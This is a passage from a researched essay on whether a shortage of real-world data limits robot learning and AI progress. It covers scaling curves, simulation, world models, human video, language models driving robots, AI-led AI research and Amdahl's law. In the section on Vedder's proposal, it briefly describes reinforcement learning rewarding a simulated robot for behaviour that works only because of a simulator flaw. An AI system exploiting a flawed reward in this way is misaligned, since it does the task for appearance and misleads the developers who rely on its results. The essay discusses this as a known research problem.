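Developers would like to rely on validation error because it is much easier to measure than success on a robot, but it does not always predict that success. It tracked robot performance closely in *EgoScale*. But in robomimic, an earlier comparison of imitation methods described in *Physical AI*, the version of a model with the lowest validation error performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often.

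One reason is that validation error measures each prediction in a situation a person created, whereas a working robot's errors compound. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations. A 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, which *Physical AI* explains, shows that the expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. Doubling the task's length could then quadruple the expected number of mistakes, even though the validation error would be the same.

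The average also weights every moment equally. A one-centimetre miss adds the same amount to the squared error whether it happens in mid-air, where it is harmless, or at a keyhole, where it ruins the attempt.

Whether data or model size mattered more in Xiaomi's experiments depended on the measure. The team also compared models of about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters, all pretrained on the full 20,000 hours. Model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did, and the team concluded that data was probably the main bottleneck. On real robots, however, the success rate rose from 61% with the smallest model to 79% with the largest, a gain of 18 points over two doublings in size, or nine per doubling. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, three doublings, added 22 points, or about seven per doubling. Judged by success rate, which is what matters to a customer, doubling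 the model size helped at least as much as doubling the data.

A high prediction error can even be useful. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets and found that some models predicted the recorded movement relatively poorly but still produced movements close to plausible ones. Such a model tends to retain several ways of doing a task, which can help in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from the outcomes of its own attempts.

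Lower error can also fail to help because developers trained the model for a different use. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after a given action. The robot uses the model to test many sequences of actions, then picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In simulated tests of simple reaching, performance improved fairly regularly with more training compute. But when a kitchen appliance was in the way, smaller models often did better than larger ones. For example, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion.

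Zholus and colleagues traced the problem to the models' training. The models had practised predicting only two steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, but getting around an obstacle requires looking further ahead. When the researchers extended the practice to ten steps and added sharper images, the larger models again did better.

### Variety and repetition

A scaling law based on hours of data counts every hour as equally informative, but *Physical AI* points out that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. In language modelling, training on the same text more than about four times brings rapidly diminishing returns.

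Too little variety in the data can make a model overfit, meaning it learns the details of its training recordings at the expense of what they have in common. Xiaomi saw this with its 2,500-hour and 5,000-hour subsets. The error on unseen recordings fell at first and then began to rise, so the team stopped those runs early. Zheng and colleagues saw similar signs with 1,000 and 2,000 hours. One benefit of more hours, then, is that a model can train for longer before it overfits.

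To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, Shi and colleagues drew three samples from the AgiBot data, each a tenth of the total. A sample from only a tenth of the settings led to a score of 0.33, and one that concentrated on the tasks most relevant to the test led to 0.36. A random tenth of the recordings of every task led to 0.46, even though fewer of its recordings involved the skills in the test. The difference between the best and worst samples, 0.13, is larger than the 0.11 gained by going from 100,000 demonstrations to a million. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better by sending collectors to more places than by asking them to record for longer.

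*Physical AI* summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Robots performed better in new places when their training data covered more environments and objects, but beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar places.

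Some kinds of variety are less useful. When two operators make the same movement at different speeds, a model that predicts a fixed number of steps is trained on two different predictions for the same situation. Shi and colleagues reduced these speed differences in the recordings, and the score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. They estimate that this helped as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

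They also doubt that a manipulation dataset needs many types of robot. A model pretrained only on data from AgiBot's robot adapted well to other arms. On one simulated arm, it matched a model pretrained on the multi-robot Open X-Embodiment collection when both had 250 demonstrations per task, and outperformed it when both had more. For walking, however, *Physical AI* cites a study in which adding new types of robot helped much more than adding data for the existing ones. How much a variety of robots helps therefore seems to depend on the skill.

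### How far ahead the curves can see

A curve that fits its measurements almost perfectly can still predict poorly for a much larger dataset. The *EgoScale* equation reaches zero error at about three million hours of data, though rounding in its printed constants could make the true figure much higher or lower. Error cannot be negative, so the real curve must flatten before then. The largest collections already contain a million hours, so this could soon matter in practice.

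Other curves fit the same range nearly as well. A power law of the kind Generalist uses, drawn through the ends of the *EgoScale* line, stays within 3% of that line from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. At a million hours, however, the power law predicts an error about two and a half times as high as the line does. Zheng and colleagues sensibly don't extrapolate beyond their data.

The AgiBot fit is even more sensitive. Shi and colleagues describe the shortfall from a perfect score as 1.24 × N^−0.08, where N is the number of demonstrations. Taken literally, halving the shortfall, which would raise the score from 0.58 to about 0.79, would require about 5,800 times the data, or nearly six billion demonstrations. However, one of their four points is artificial. A power law cannot include zero data, so for the model without pretraining they substituted the number of demonstrations used to adapt it to the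 tasks. Without that point, the exponent is about 0.10, and halving the shortfall would require about 1,000 times the data. This is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach near-perfect reliability by collecting more of the same kind of data.

Zholus and colleagues ran a better test of extrapolation. They fitted formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against models with 4 and 8 billion. Their preferred formula relates error to training compute and lets the exponent change as compute grows. Its predictions for the larger models were two to three times as accurate as those of an ordinary power law. They chose this formula from four candidates because it did best on those larger models, so the test was a little easier than a real forecast.

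The same formula suggests that their models had learned nearly all they could from the data. The researchers had trained them repeatedly on a fixed set of recordings containing 6,692 hours of robot actions, and the fitted error was already close to its floor. They expect further progress to require more varied recordings, not just larger models.

Models that control robots can gain abilities abruptly even when their prediction error falls smoothly. In the simulated tests by Zholus and colleagues, models learned to move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training. Carrying an object took about three times as many. No model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10²² operations, a hundred times the amount needed for reaching. No one could have told from the gradual decline in prediction error alone when pushing would begin to work.

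For very precise work, more demonstrations may not be enough at all. *Physical AI* reports a 2026 study of simulated assembly in which the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate followed this formula:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the error the task tolerates, such as the clearance around a peg, and m and n are fitted constants. The constant c is a limit that depends on the sensors and the demonstrator's performance. As P approaches c, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. A developer who needs an error below c has to buy better sensors or find better demonstrators.

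*Physical AI* describes a longer curve from a study of self-driving that used 500,000 hours of driving data. The model's error followed a power law in compute, and performance also improved in tests where the model's own decisions affected what happened next. For manipulation, Zholus and colleagues mention a million-hour study by Dyna Robotics, which measured how well its model predicted actions. Neither study shows how quickly a household robot would improve with a million hours of data.

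Readers also cannot combine the robot results into one general curve, because each team chose its own tasks and scoring. Companies ran most of these experiments, and a company has more reason to publish a curve that keeps improving than one that has gone flat. Blind tests do not solve this problem, but sharing models helps. Zholus and colleagues released all their trained models and the code for training them and running them on robots, so other laboratories can test the models on tasks of their own choosing.

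A scaling law is more dependable within a single company. Generalist uses its formula to estimate how much data it needs to reach a given error on a customer's task, and has extended the curve for handling clothes to a billion movement sequences. Such an estimate is most reliable for a modest increase in the same kind of data, with the same robot and task. The company cannot use it to predict whether a robot that has learned to hang up shirts will also be able to iron them.

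## Can simulation and general-purpose models replace real-world data?

Developers who lack recordings of real robots have four main substitutes: physics simulators, models that generate images of what would happen next, recordings of people, and general-purpose language models. Simulation has nearly removed the need for real recordings when teaching robots to walk. When teaching them to handle objects, the substitutes have so far reduced the amount of robot data needed or replaced it with real data that is cheaper to collect.

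### Physics simulation

A physics simulator calculates how objects move. It takes a robot's current position and the command to its motors, works out where everything will be a few milliseconds later, and repeats the calculation. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking, and the action labels require no extra work because the program generates every movement. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay on simulation in robotics, cites the NVIDIA researcher Jim Fan's idea of training ten thousand simulated robots in parallel and treating the real world as one more simulation. Even at normal speed, ten thousand robots would gather over a year of experience in an hour.

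Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026), a set of course slides, describes a common way to teach robots to walk. A "teacher" controller trains in simulation by reinforcement learning, using information that a real robot could not measure, such as ground friction. A "student" controller then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the joints and a motion sensor. Those readings change when a foot slips, so the student can adapt to a slippery floor without a friction measurement.

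The difficulty is that no simulator matches reality exactly. Stanford course notes express this with two equations:

x_sim(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)

x_real(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, u is the command, and e is the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each part. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulated and real results, and it may make a robot that relies on the simulated result stumble.

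Developers can make a robot less sensitive to this mismatch by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle has lost 0.2 millimetres of material after 1,200 hours of use. The simulator doesn't include this wear, but if the robot trained with many slightly different amounts of friction and mass, it can handle the worn ankle as another such variation.

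This works well for walking because a robot's body consists mostly of rigid parts whose sizes and weights the manufacturer knows, and it touches the world mainly through its feet. The student controller also uses no camera images, so the simulated ground doesn't need to look real.

A shirt is much harder to simulate. Every part of the fabric can move separately, the fabric rubs against itself as it folds, and stiffness varies from shirt to shirt. A slightly different grip can produce a completely different fold. Cables cause similar problems because they bend, twist and snag. The developer would have to randomise far more settings, and the robot also needs realistic images to see what it is holding. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, skills learned in simulation tend to fail at the point of contact.

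To train GR00T N1, a humanoid robot model released in 2025, NVIDIA used simulation to generate variations on a small number of human demonstrations of handling objects. NVIDIA reports that this produced over 750,000 synthetic trajectories, or simulated recordings of a robot's movements, in 11 hours. A person would have needed about 6,500 hours to demonstrate as much. Adding the synthetic data improved the model's performance by 40% compared with real data alone. If that gain is relative, a model that had succeeded 50% of the time would succeed 70% of the time.

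Real recordings remained valuable. On a physical humanoid, GR00T N1 succeeded 42.6% of the time with a tenth of the available task recordings, nearly matching the 46.4% that an older imitation method achieved with all of them. Its pretraining saved a lot of task data, but using all the recordings raised its success rate by 34 percentage points, to 76.8%. The saving can't be attributed entirely to synthetic trajectories, because the pretraining also included human video and real robot data.

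A later version also depended on training data that matched the robot. *GR00T N1.6*, by the Zurich robotics club ETHRC, reports a test in which the model had to pick up a drink can with a simulated Google robot. The model failed all 20 attempts before further training on a dataset for that robot and succeeded in all 20 afterward.

Simulators are getting better at modeling soft objects. Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, is now more closely integrated with Newton, a physics engine that can model cloth, cables and a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. In one test of dexterous manipulation, training was up to 2.5 times as fast as with the previous combination. But faster training doesn't make the simulated cloth more accurate, and whether the skill works on a real shirt depends on that accuracy.

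### Learned world models

A learned world model learns from video to predict the next images, including how a shirt falls when someone lets go of a sleeve, so developers don't have to write equations for cloth. They can use it to compare possible actions and to let a robot model practise inside the world model's predictions.

A team led by NVIDIA researchers released DreamDojo, a model that simulates robots, in early 2026. It learned from 44,711 hours of human video. The footage had no labels for robot actions, so the model learned its own codes for what changed between frames. The researchers then trained it on a smaller set of recordings from the robot they wanted to simulate, so it could connect that robot's commands with those changes. A faster version generates almost 11 images a second, enough for a person to steer a virtual robot through the predicted scene.

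The images a learned model generates can look right and still be physically wrong. Because video lacks force data, a model may predict that a weak grip opens a tight jar. Errors also build up over a series of predictions, as they did in the RoboJEPA models. If a physics simulator has the wrong friction value, the error is at least consistent, and an engineer can look up the value and change it, whereas a learned model has no such value to change.

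World models can also play a smaller role, by generating pictures of the near future to guide a separate robot model. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence that uses an image generator this way. For the instruction "open the fridge door", a generated picture of the gripper on the handle shows how to hold it, which the instruction doesn't specify. The robot model then works out the movements. With this and other additions, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

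It achieved this with a great deal of real data, including recordings of failures. Developers usually discard failures because a model that imitates them will repeat them. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. With these labels, the model could learn from clumsy attempts during training and still aim for good ones in use.

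NVIDIA's GR00T 2 combines image prediction and robot control in one model. Docca reports that, without any demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of 50 at least once, which is a low bar. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. That is very little new data per task, though the model had already learned from large collections of robot and human recordings.

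### Learning from people

Human video is real data, but it can replace robot data if a model learns to transfer skills from a hand to a gripper. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested when this happens. They started with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and filmed people with cameras worn on the head and both wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted their motion into the same format as a robot gripper's. The software could not reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper only from robot data.

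The researchers then trained the model on an even mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. For each task, only the human recordings contained the new element that the test required.

| Task | New element in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
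| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the share of objects or eggs that ended up in the right place. All four gains came from just 14 hours of human recordings.

These gains depended on the model's pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. At 0% and 25%, human video did not help. On the dresser task, it may have hurt at first, and gains appeared only above 50%. At 75% and 100%, the benefit was large, and adding data from other types of robot increased it.

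This is probably because a model with little pretraining represents hands and grippers as unrelated. When the researchers examined the models' internal representations of the images, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters in the weakly pretrained models and overlapped in the others. With enough variety in pretraining, a model seems to learn a task such as putting an egg in a carton in a way that applies to both hands and grippers.

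Human recordings were nearly as useful as recordings from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks. They were much less useful for clearing a table, where the score was 25% with human recordings and 65% with the target robot's. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with that task, but less than the target robot's own data. In this study, cheap human video reduced the need for new robot data only because the company had already paid for a large and varied collection of robot data.

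Generalist took the opposite approach with GEN-1, using no robot data until the end of training, when it added about an hour of recordings for each task. GEN-1 serviced robot vacuum cleaners, folded boxes and packed phones with a 99% success rate on each task. Across the three tasks, its predecessor GEN-0 averaged 64% and a model with no pretraining averaged 19%. On vacuum servicing alone, GEN-0 succeeded 50% of the time and the model with no pretraining 2%. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, down from about 34.

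Differences in the amount and timing of the human data may explain why the two results differ. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of head-camera video late in training, while Generalist started with half a million hours from wearable devices. At that scale, human data may provide the variety that a robot collection provided for π0.5. *EgoScale*'s use of 54 hours of closely matched data to finish training is consistent with this explanation. GEN-1 is the best evidence that a developer can do almost entirely without robot recordings, at least for simple tasks, but it used an enormous amount of another kind of real data.

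### Language models that control robots

In September 2026, people began connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to robot arms. Language models had helped to control robots before, but mostly as planners. In a 2022 Google system, for example, a language model split cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software produced the movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Astra uses camera images to specify where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

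In tests by the robot-testing group Robocurve, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) attributes the difference to weak control of fine contact and force. Fitting the puzzle piece requires more precision than placing the block, which can be off by several centimetres and still land in the bowl.

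General-purpose models have improved quickly at robot tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

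Language models can also control a robot by writing programs. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, looks at the result and corrects it. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent could use this ordinary cycle to discover ways of handling objects without robot demonstrations. Earlier models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 struggled in tests unless people supplied ready-made functions for common operations, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. Automatic debugging and a growing library of reusable code made up for the lack of these functions.

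Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, but no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack.

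Cost and speed are serious problems too. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that Astra chose and handled the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software, at about $5 an attempt. On much harder real-robot tasks, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the cost could drop to $12 within a year if the pace since September holds, but this is based on about three months of unusually fast progress.

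Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan a movement, so it can handle a block resting on a table but not a rolling one. 机器之心 reports that when someone had it control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. Researchers Williams interviewed disagree about whether this limitation will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that such models will take over, because they react slowly to sudden changes and are too big to run on the robot itself.

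One compromise is to have a language model supervise a faster robot model. In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that supervision slightly reduced performance on tasks the robot model could already do, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher who co-authored *π0.7*, writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI's Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to have egocentric human video and teleoperated robot data in its pretraining. On his account, Astra needs no demonstrations of a new task because OpenAI had already trained it on recordings of many other tasks, not just on data from the internet.

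Playground similarly suggests that developers are now training their newest models specifically for robots, though it notes that its public results cannot prove this. Across 21 language models, better coders were usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra controlled them far better than its coding scores predicted. The original GPT-6 Astra does not stand out, but it was one of the models used to calculate the trend, so the comparison reveals little about how OpenAI trained it.

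### Vedder's case for simulation built from real scenes

Vedder argues in a November 2026 essay that robot learning will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then added a smaller set of carefully chosen examples, many bought from companies that paid people to write them. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. Vedder considers this last stage essential because a model that only imitates can learn to guess confidently, while one rewarded for results has to detect and correct its mistakes.

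Vedder places robotics somewhere between the first two stages, with the methods but not the data. Companies often improve a robot by letting it try a task while a person corrects it, then training on the corrections. Vedder thinks nobody can afford to keep doing this for every new task until the robot does it reliably.

Vedder calls the proposed solution "real to sim to real". A developer records a real scene, rebuilds it in a traditional physics simulator, and lets the robot practise there by reinforcement learning before it returns to the real scene. Early versions exist. Docca reports that the company MicroAGI uses automatically built simulations to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables. 机器之心 describes a researcher who gave Astra video and movement data from a robot demonstration, from which Astra reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties. If AI agents can build these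 simulations cheaply, a few minutes of real recording could support thousands of hours of practice.

One weakness in the comparison with language models is that a robot's success in simulation is harder to verify. A program can check a sum exactly, but a simulator can check only whether a plug went into a simulated socket, and that result is informative only if the simulated friction and flexibility are right. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours any behaviour that earns the reward. If a simulated cable is slightly too stiff, the robot may learn to push it in a way that works only in the simulator. Randomly varying the stiffness helps, but a camera cannot measure how heavy or slippery an object is. Measuring those properties may require handling the real object, which means collecting more sensor data.

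Reinforcement learning also needs occasional success to get started. If a robot never gets a sock into the washing machine, there is nothing to reinforce unless the developer designs rewards for partial progress. The 40 tasks that GR00T 2 completed at least once therefore matter more for reinforcement learning than they would to a customer. But NVIDIA used large amounts of real data to get the model to that point. Vedder accepts this, since large-scale imitation is the first half of the proposal.

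A more direct objection is that Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% on its tasks without a large simulation dataset, partly because its robots learned from their own experience. This supports Vedder's view that robots must learn from results, but suggests they may not need a simulator to do so. Vedder could reply that Generalist chose fairly simple, repetitive jobs, and that an hour of robot time for each one adds up when a household robot needs thousands of skills in thousands of different kitchens. At one hour each, ten thousand skills would take ten thousand robot hours, which a company with a hundred robots could record in a few weeks. It is less clear whether one hour would be enough for each skill.

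## Would a shortage of real-world data slow AI as a whole?

People who warn that AI lacks real-world data may mean that the shortage limits robots, that it limits what AI can do for science and the economy, or that it limits AI systems' general ability to reason and solve problems. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. For example, a robot's failure to load a dishwasher is weak evidence that a model can't prove a theorem.

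The evidence that a shortage of real-world data would slow AI is strongest for robots. More data of the right kind improved robots in every scaling experiment, and the best substitutes for robot recordings still needed large amounts of other real data.

Even plentiful recordings do not guarantee fast progress. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared fields by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon was doubling every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Tesla can draw on recordings from millions of customers' cars, with action labels, so a lack of recordings is unlikely to be the main reason. A car has to get through rare and dangerous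 situations the first time, whereas a programmer can rerun a program that fails.

### Progress without new sensor data

AI progress sped up in 2026, most of all in fields where a computer can check the answer, even though developers had already used much of the best text. If general ability depended on new sensor data, progress should have slowed.

Two results that AI helped produce in 2026 required no measurements of the physical world. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The result came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture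 about prime numbers.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) explain how a model can learn mathematics with so little outside data. David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found the field. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trying steps in a program that accepts only valid ones. This required only computation, whereas a robot that needed a minute for each of a hundred million attempts would have to work nonstop for about 190 years.

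Software offers the same kind of feedback, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

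AI is also doing a growing share of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of this work its own models perform. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

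METR staff then examined whether this was speeding up progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR considered data of any kind as a possible limit.

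There is little reason to expect a shortage of sensor data to slow AI as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a new model into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, such as deciding what to try. Both are done almost entirely on computers. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, where AI develops its own successors, only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

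Learning from existing data has sped up too. In 2025, Silver and Sutton thought that progress from imitating human data was slowing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses newer figures from OpenAI. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase, using an average of the loss described earlier with "Mary had a little lamb". This average fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

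These figures don't rule out a contribution from sensor data, since according to Vedder, Astra's pretraining included egocentric video and robot recordings. But a video of someone folding towels is unlikely to help a model much in predicting the next line of a program. Better algorithms or more compute are more likely explanations.

### Weaknesses that more sensors would not fix

Today's models still have serious weaknesses outside robotics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index, attempted real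 tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap at OpenAI and Google. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on how the two companies' staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

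These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon automate all office work, but a lack of sensor data does not seem to be the obstacle. Designing an evaluation or writing a report requires no camera or robot, but there is no quick and reliable way to check whether the result is good. Some of this difficulty may also be temporary. Newsroom America notes that newer models are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

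Silver and Sutton have a better argument for the importance of real-world data. They imagine a model trained on human thought from three hundred years ago. It would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it could not have found the errors in them just by thinking harder. People found those errors by checking predictions against observations. A model trained only on today's knowledge may likewise become an "echo chamber" of today's mistakes.

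A shortage of real-world data is more likely to limit what AI can discover in the natural sciences than its general ability. Many brilliant people have held false theories of physics, and a model can likewise be very good at reasoning, programming and mathematics while getting physics wrong. Even the limit on discovery may be some way off, since scientists have archives of measurements that nobody has fully analysed.

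A shortage of robot data could still slow general AI indirectly, through hardware. AI research needs chips, and Epoch AI reports that demand for them still exceeds supply. People and specialised machines build chip factories today. If AI companies eventually wanted new factories faster than human workers could build them, they would need capable robots, and a shortage of data to train those robots would then limit the compute available for AI research.

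### Learning at the speed of the world

AI's effect on science and the economy depends on more than what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. A hospital can buy a new model in a day, but it may need years to establish that the model is safe and reorganise its work around it.

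Adoption also affects how fast products improve. Narayanan writes in lecture slides, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Developers release a product where mistakes do little harm, find out how it fails, improve it and then try it somewhere riskier. Each round takes as long as the failures take to show up. Self-driving, Narayanan's example, took decades. Prospect, a British magazine, attributes much of the delay to unusual situations on the road, and reports that the two researchers expect AI to need decades to transform most fields.

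In this argument, a lack of time and permission limits real-world data as much as a lack of sensors does. A hospital may already record all the patient data a researcher could want, but those records do not show how doctors would behave if an AI system advised them. To find out, someone has to install the system and observe how the doctors respond.

Silver and Sutton also want AI to learn by doing, but they are much more optimistic about how fast this can happen. They predict that data from agents' own interactions will eventually far exceed human data. An agent would learn from "grounded" rewards, measured consequences such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new alloy, instead of a person's opinion of its plan. Silver illustrated this kind of learning with a video of a baby picking up toys in a talk described by Physics World, but its successes so far have come in the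 virtual worlds of computing and mathematics. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials, which they say may act as "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

Evidence from the past year supports the idea that feedback determines how quickly AI is adopted, but not the idea that adoption always happens at human speed. Narayanan's slides cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. But inside Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. An AI laboratory owns the model, employs its users and can often see within hours whether a change worked, which few hospitals or building firms can do.

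*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical and that benchmarks can overstate usefulness, but argues that their essay understates how much AI could change human life. The two positions are partly compatible, because a technology can be adopted slowly and still have enormous effects.

### The speed-limit formula

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. Suppose AI speeds up a share d of the project by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then runs S times as fast:

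S = 1 / ((1 − d) + d/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a ten-year project where AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster, d is 0.8 and k is 100. Eight years of work shrink to about a month, but the other two years remain, so the project takes 2.08 years and runs only 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only 5 times as fast. Extending AI's help to 91% of the work, at the same hundredfold speed, would make the project about 10 times as fast.

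Drug development has much more slow work than this example. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to Improve R&D Productivity*, gave typical durations for each stage. Finding and refining a molecule took 4.5 years, laboratory and animal safety tests one year, clinical trials 6.5 years, and approval and launch 1.5 years, for a total of 13.5 years. If AI made finding and refining the molecule a hundred times faster, d would be one third. The drug would then arrive after about nine years instead of 13.5, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

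That is generous to AI, because the search includes making molecules and testing them on cells, which a model cannot do by computation alone. The table assumes, for illustration, that this lab work takes half of the 4.5 years.

| What AI speeds up | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 years | 1.0 |
| Design and analysis, 100 times | 11.3 years | 1.2 |
| The same, plus bench work 5 times | 9.5 years | 1.4 |
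| The whole search for a molecule, 100 times | 9.0 years | 1.5 |
| The whole search 100 times, plus trials and approval 2 times | 5.0 years | 2.7 |

Halving the time for trials and approval saves four years, nearly as much as eliminating the search for a molecule. Trials are hard to shorten because they are a way of collecting real-world data. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years, researchers have to follow patients for two years. They can't get the answer from existing records, because nobody has taken the drug before.

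One weakness of the formula as a forecast is that it describes how long a single project takes, while society may care more about how many projects succeed. Paul and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. If AI doubled that share by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if none arrived sooner.

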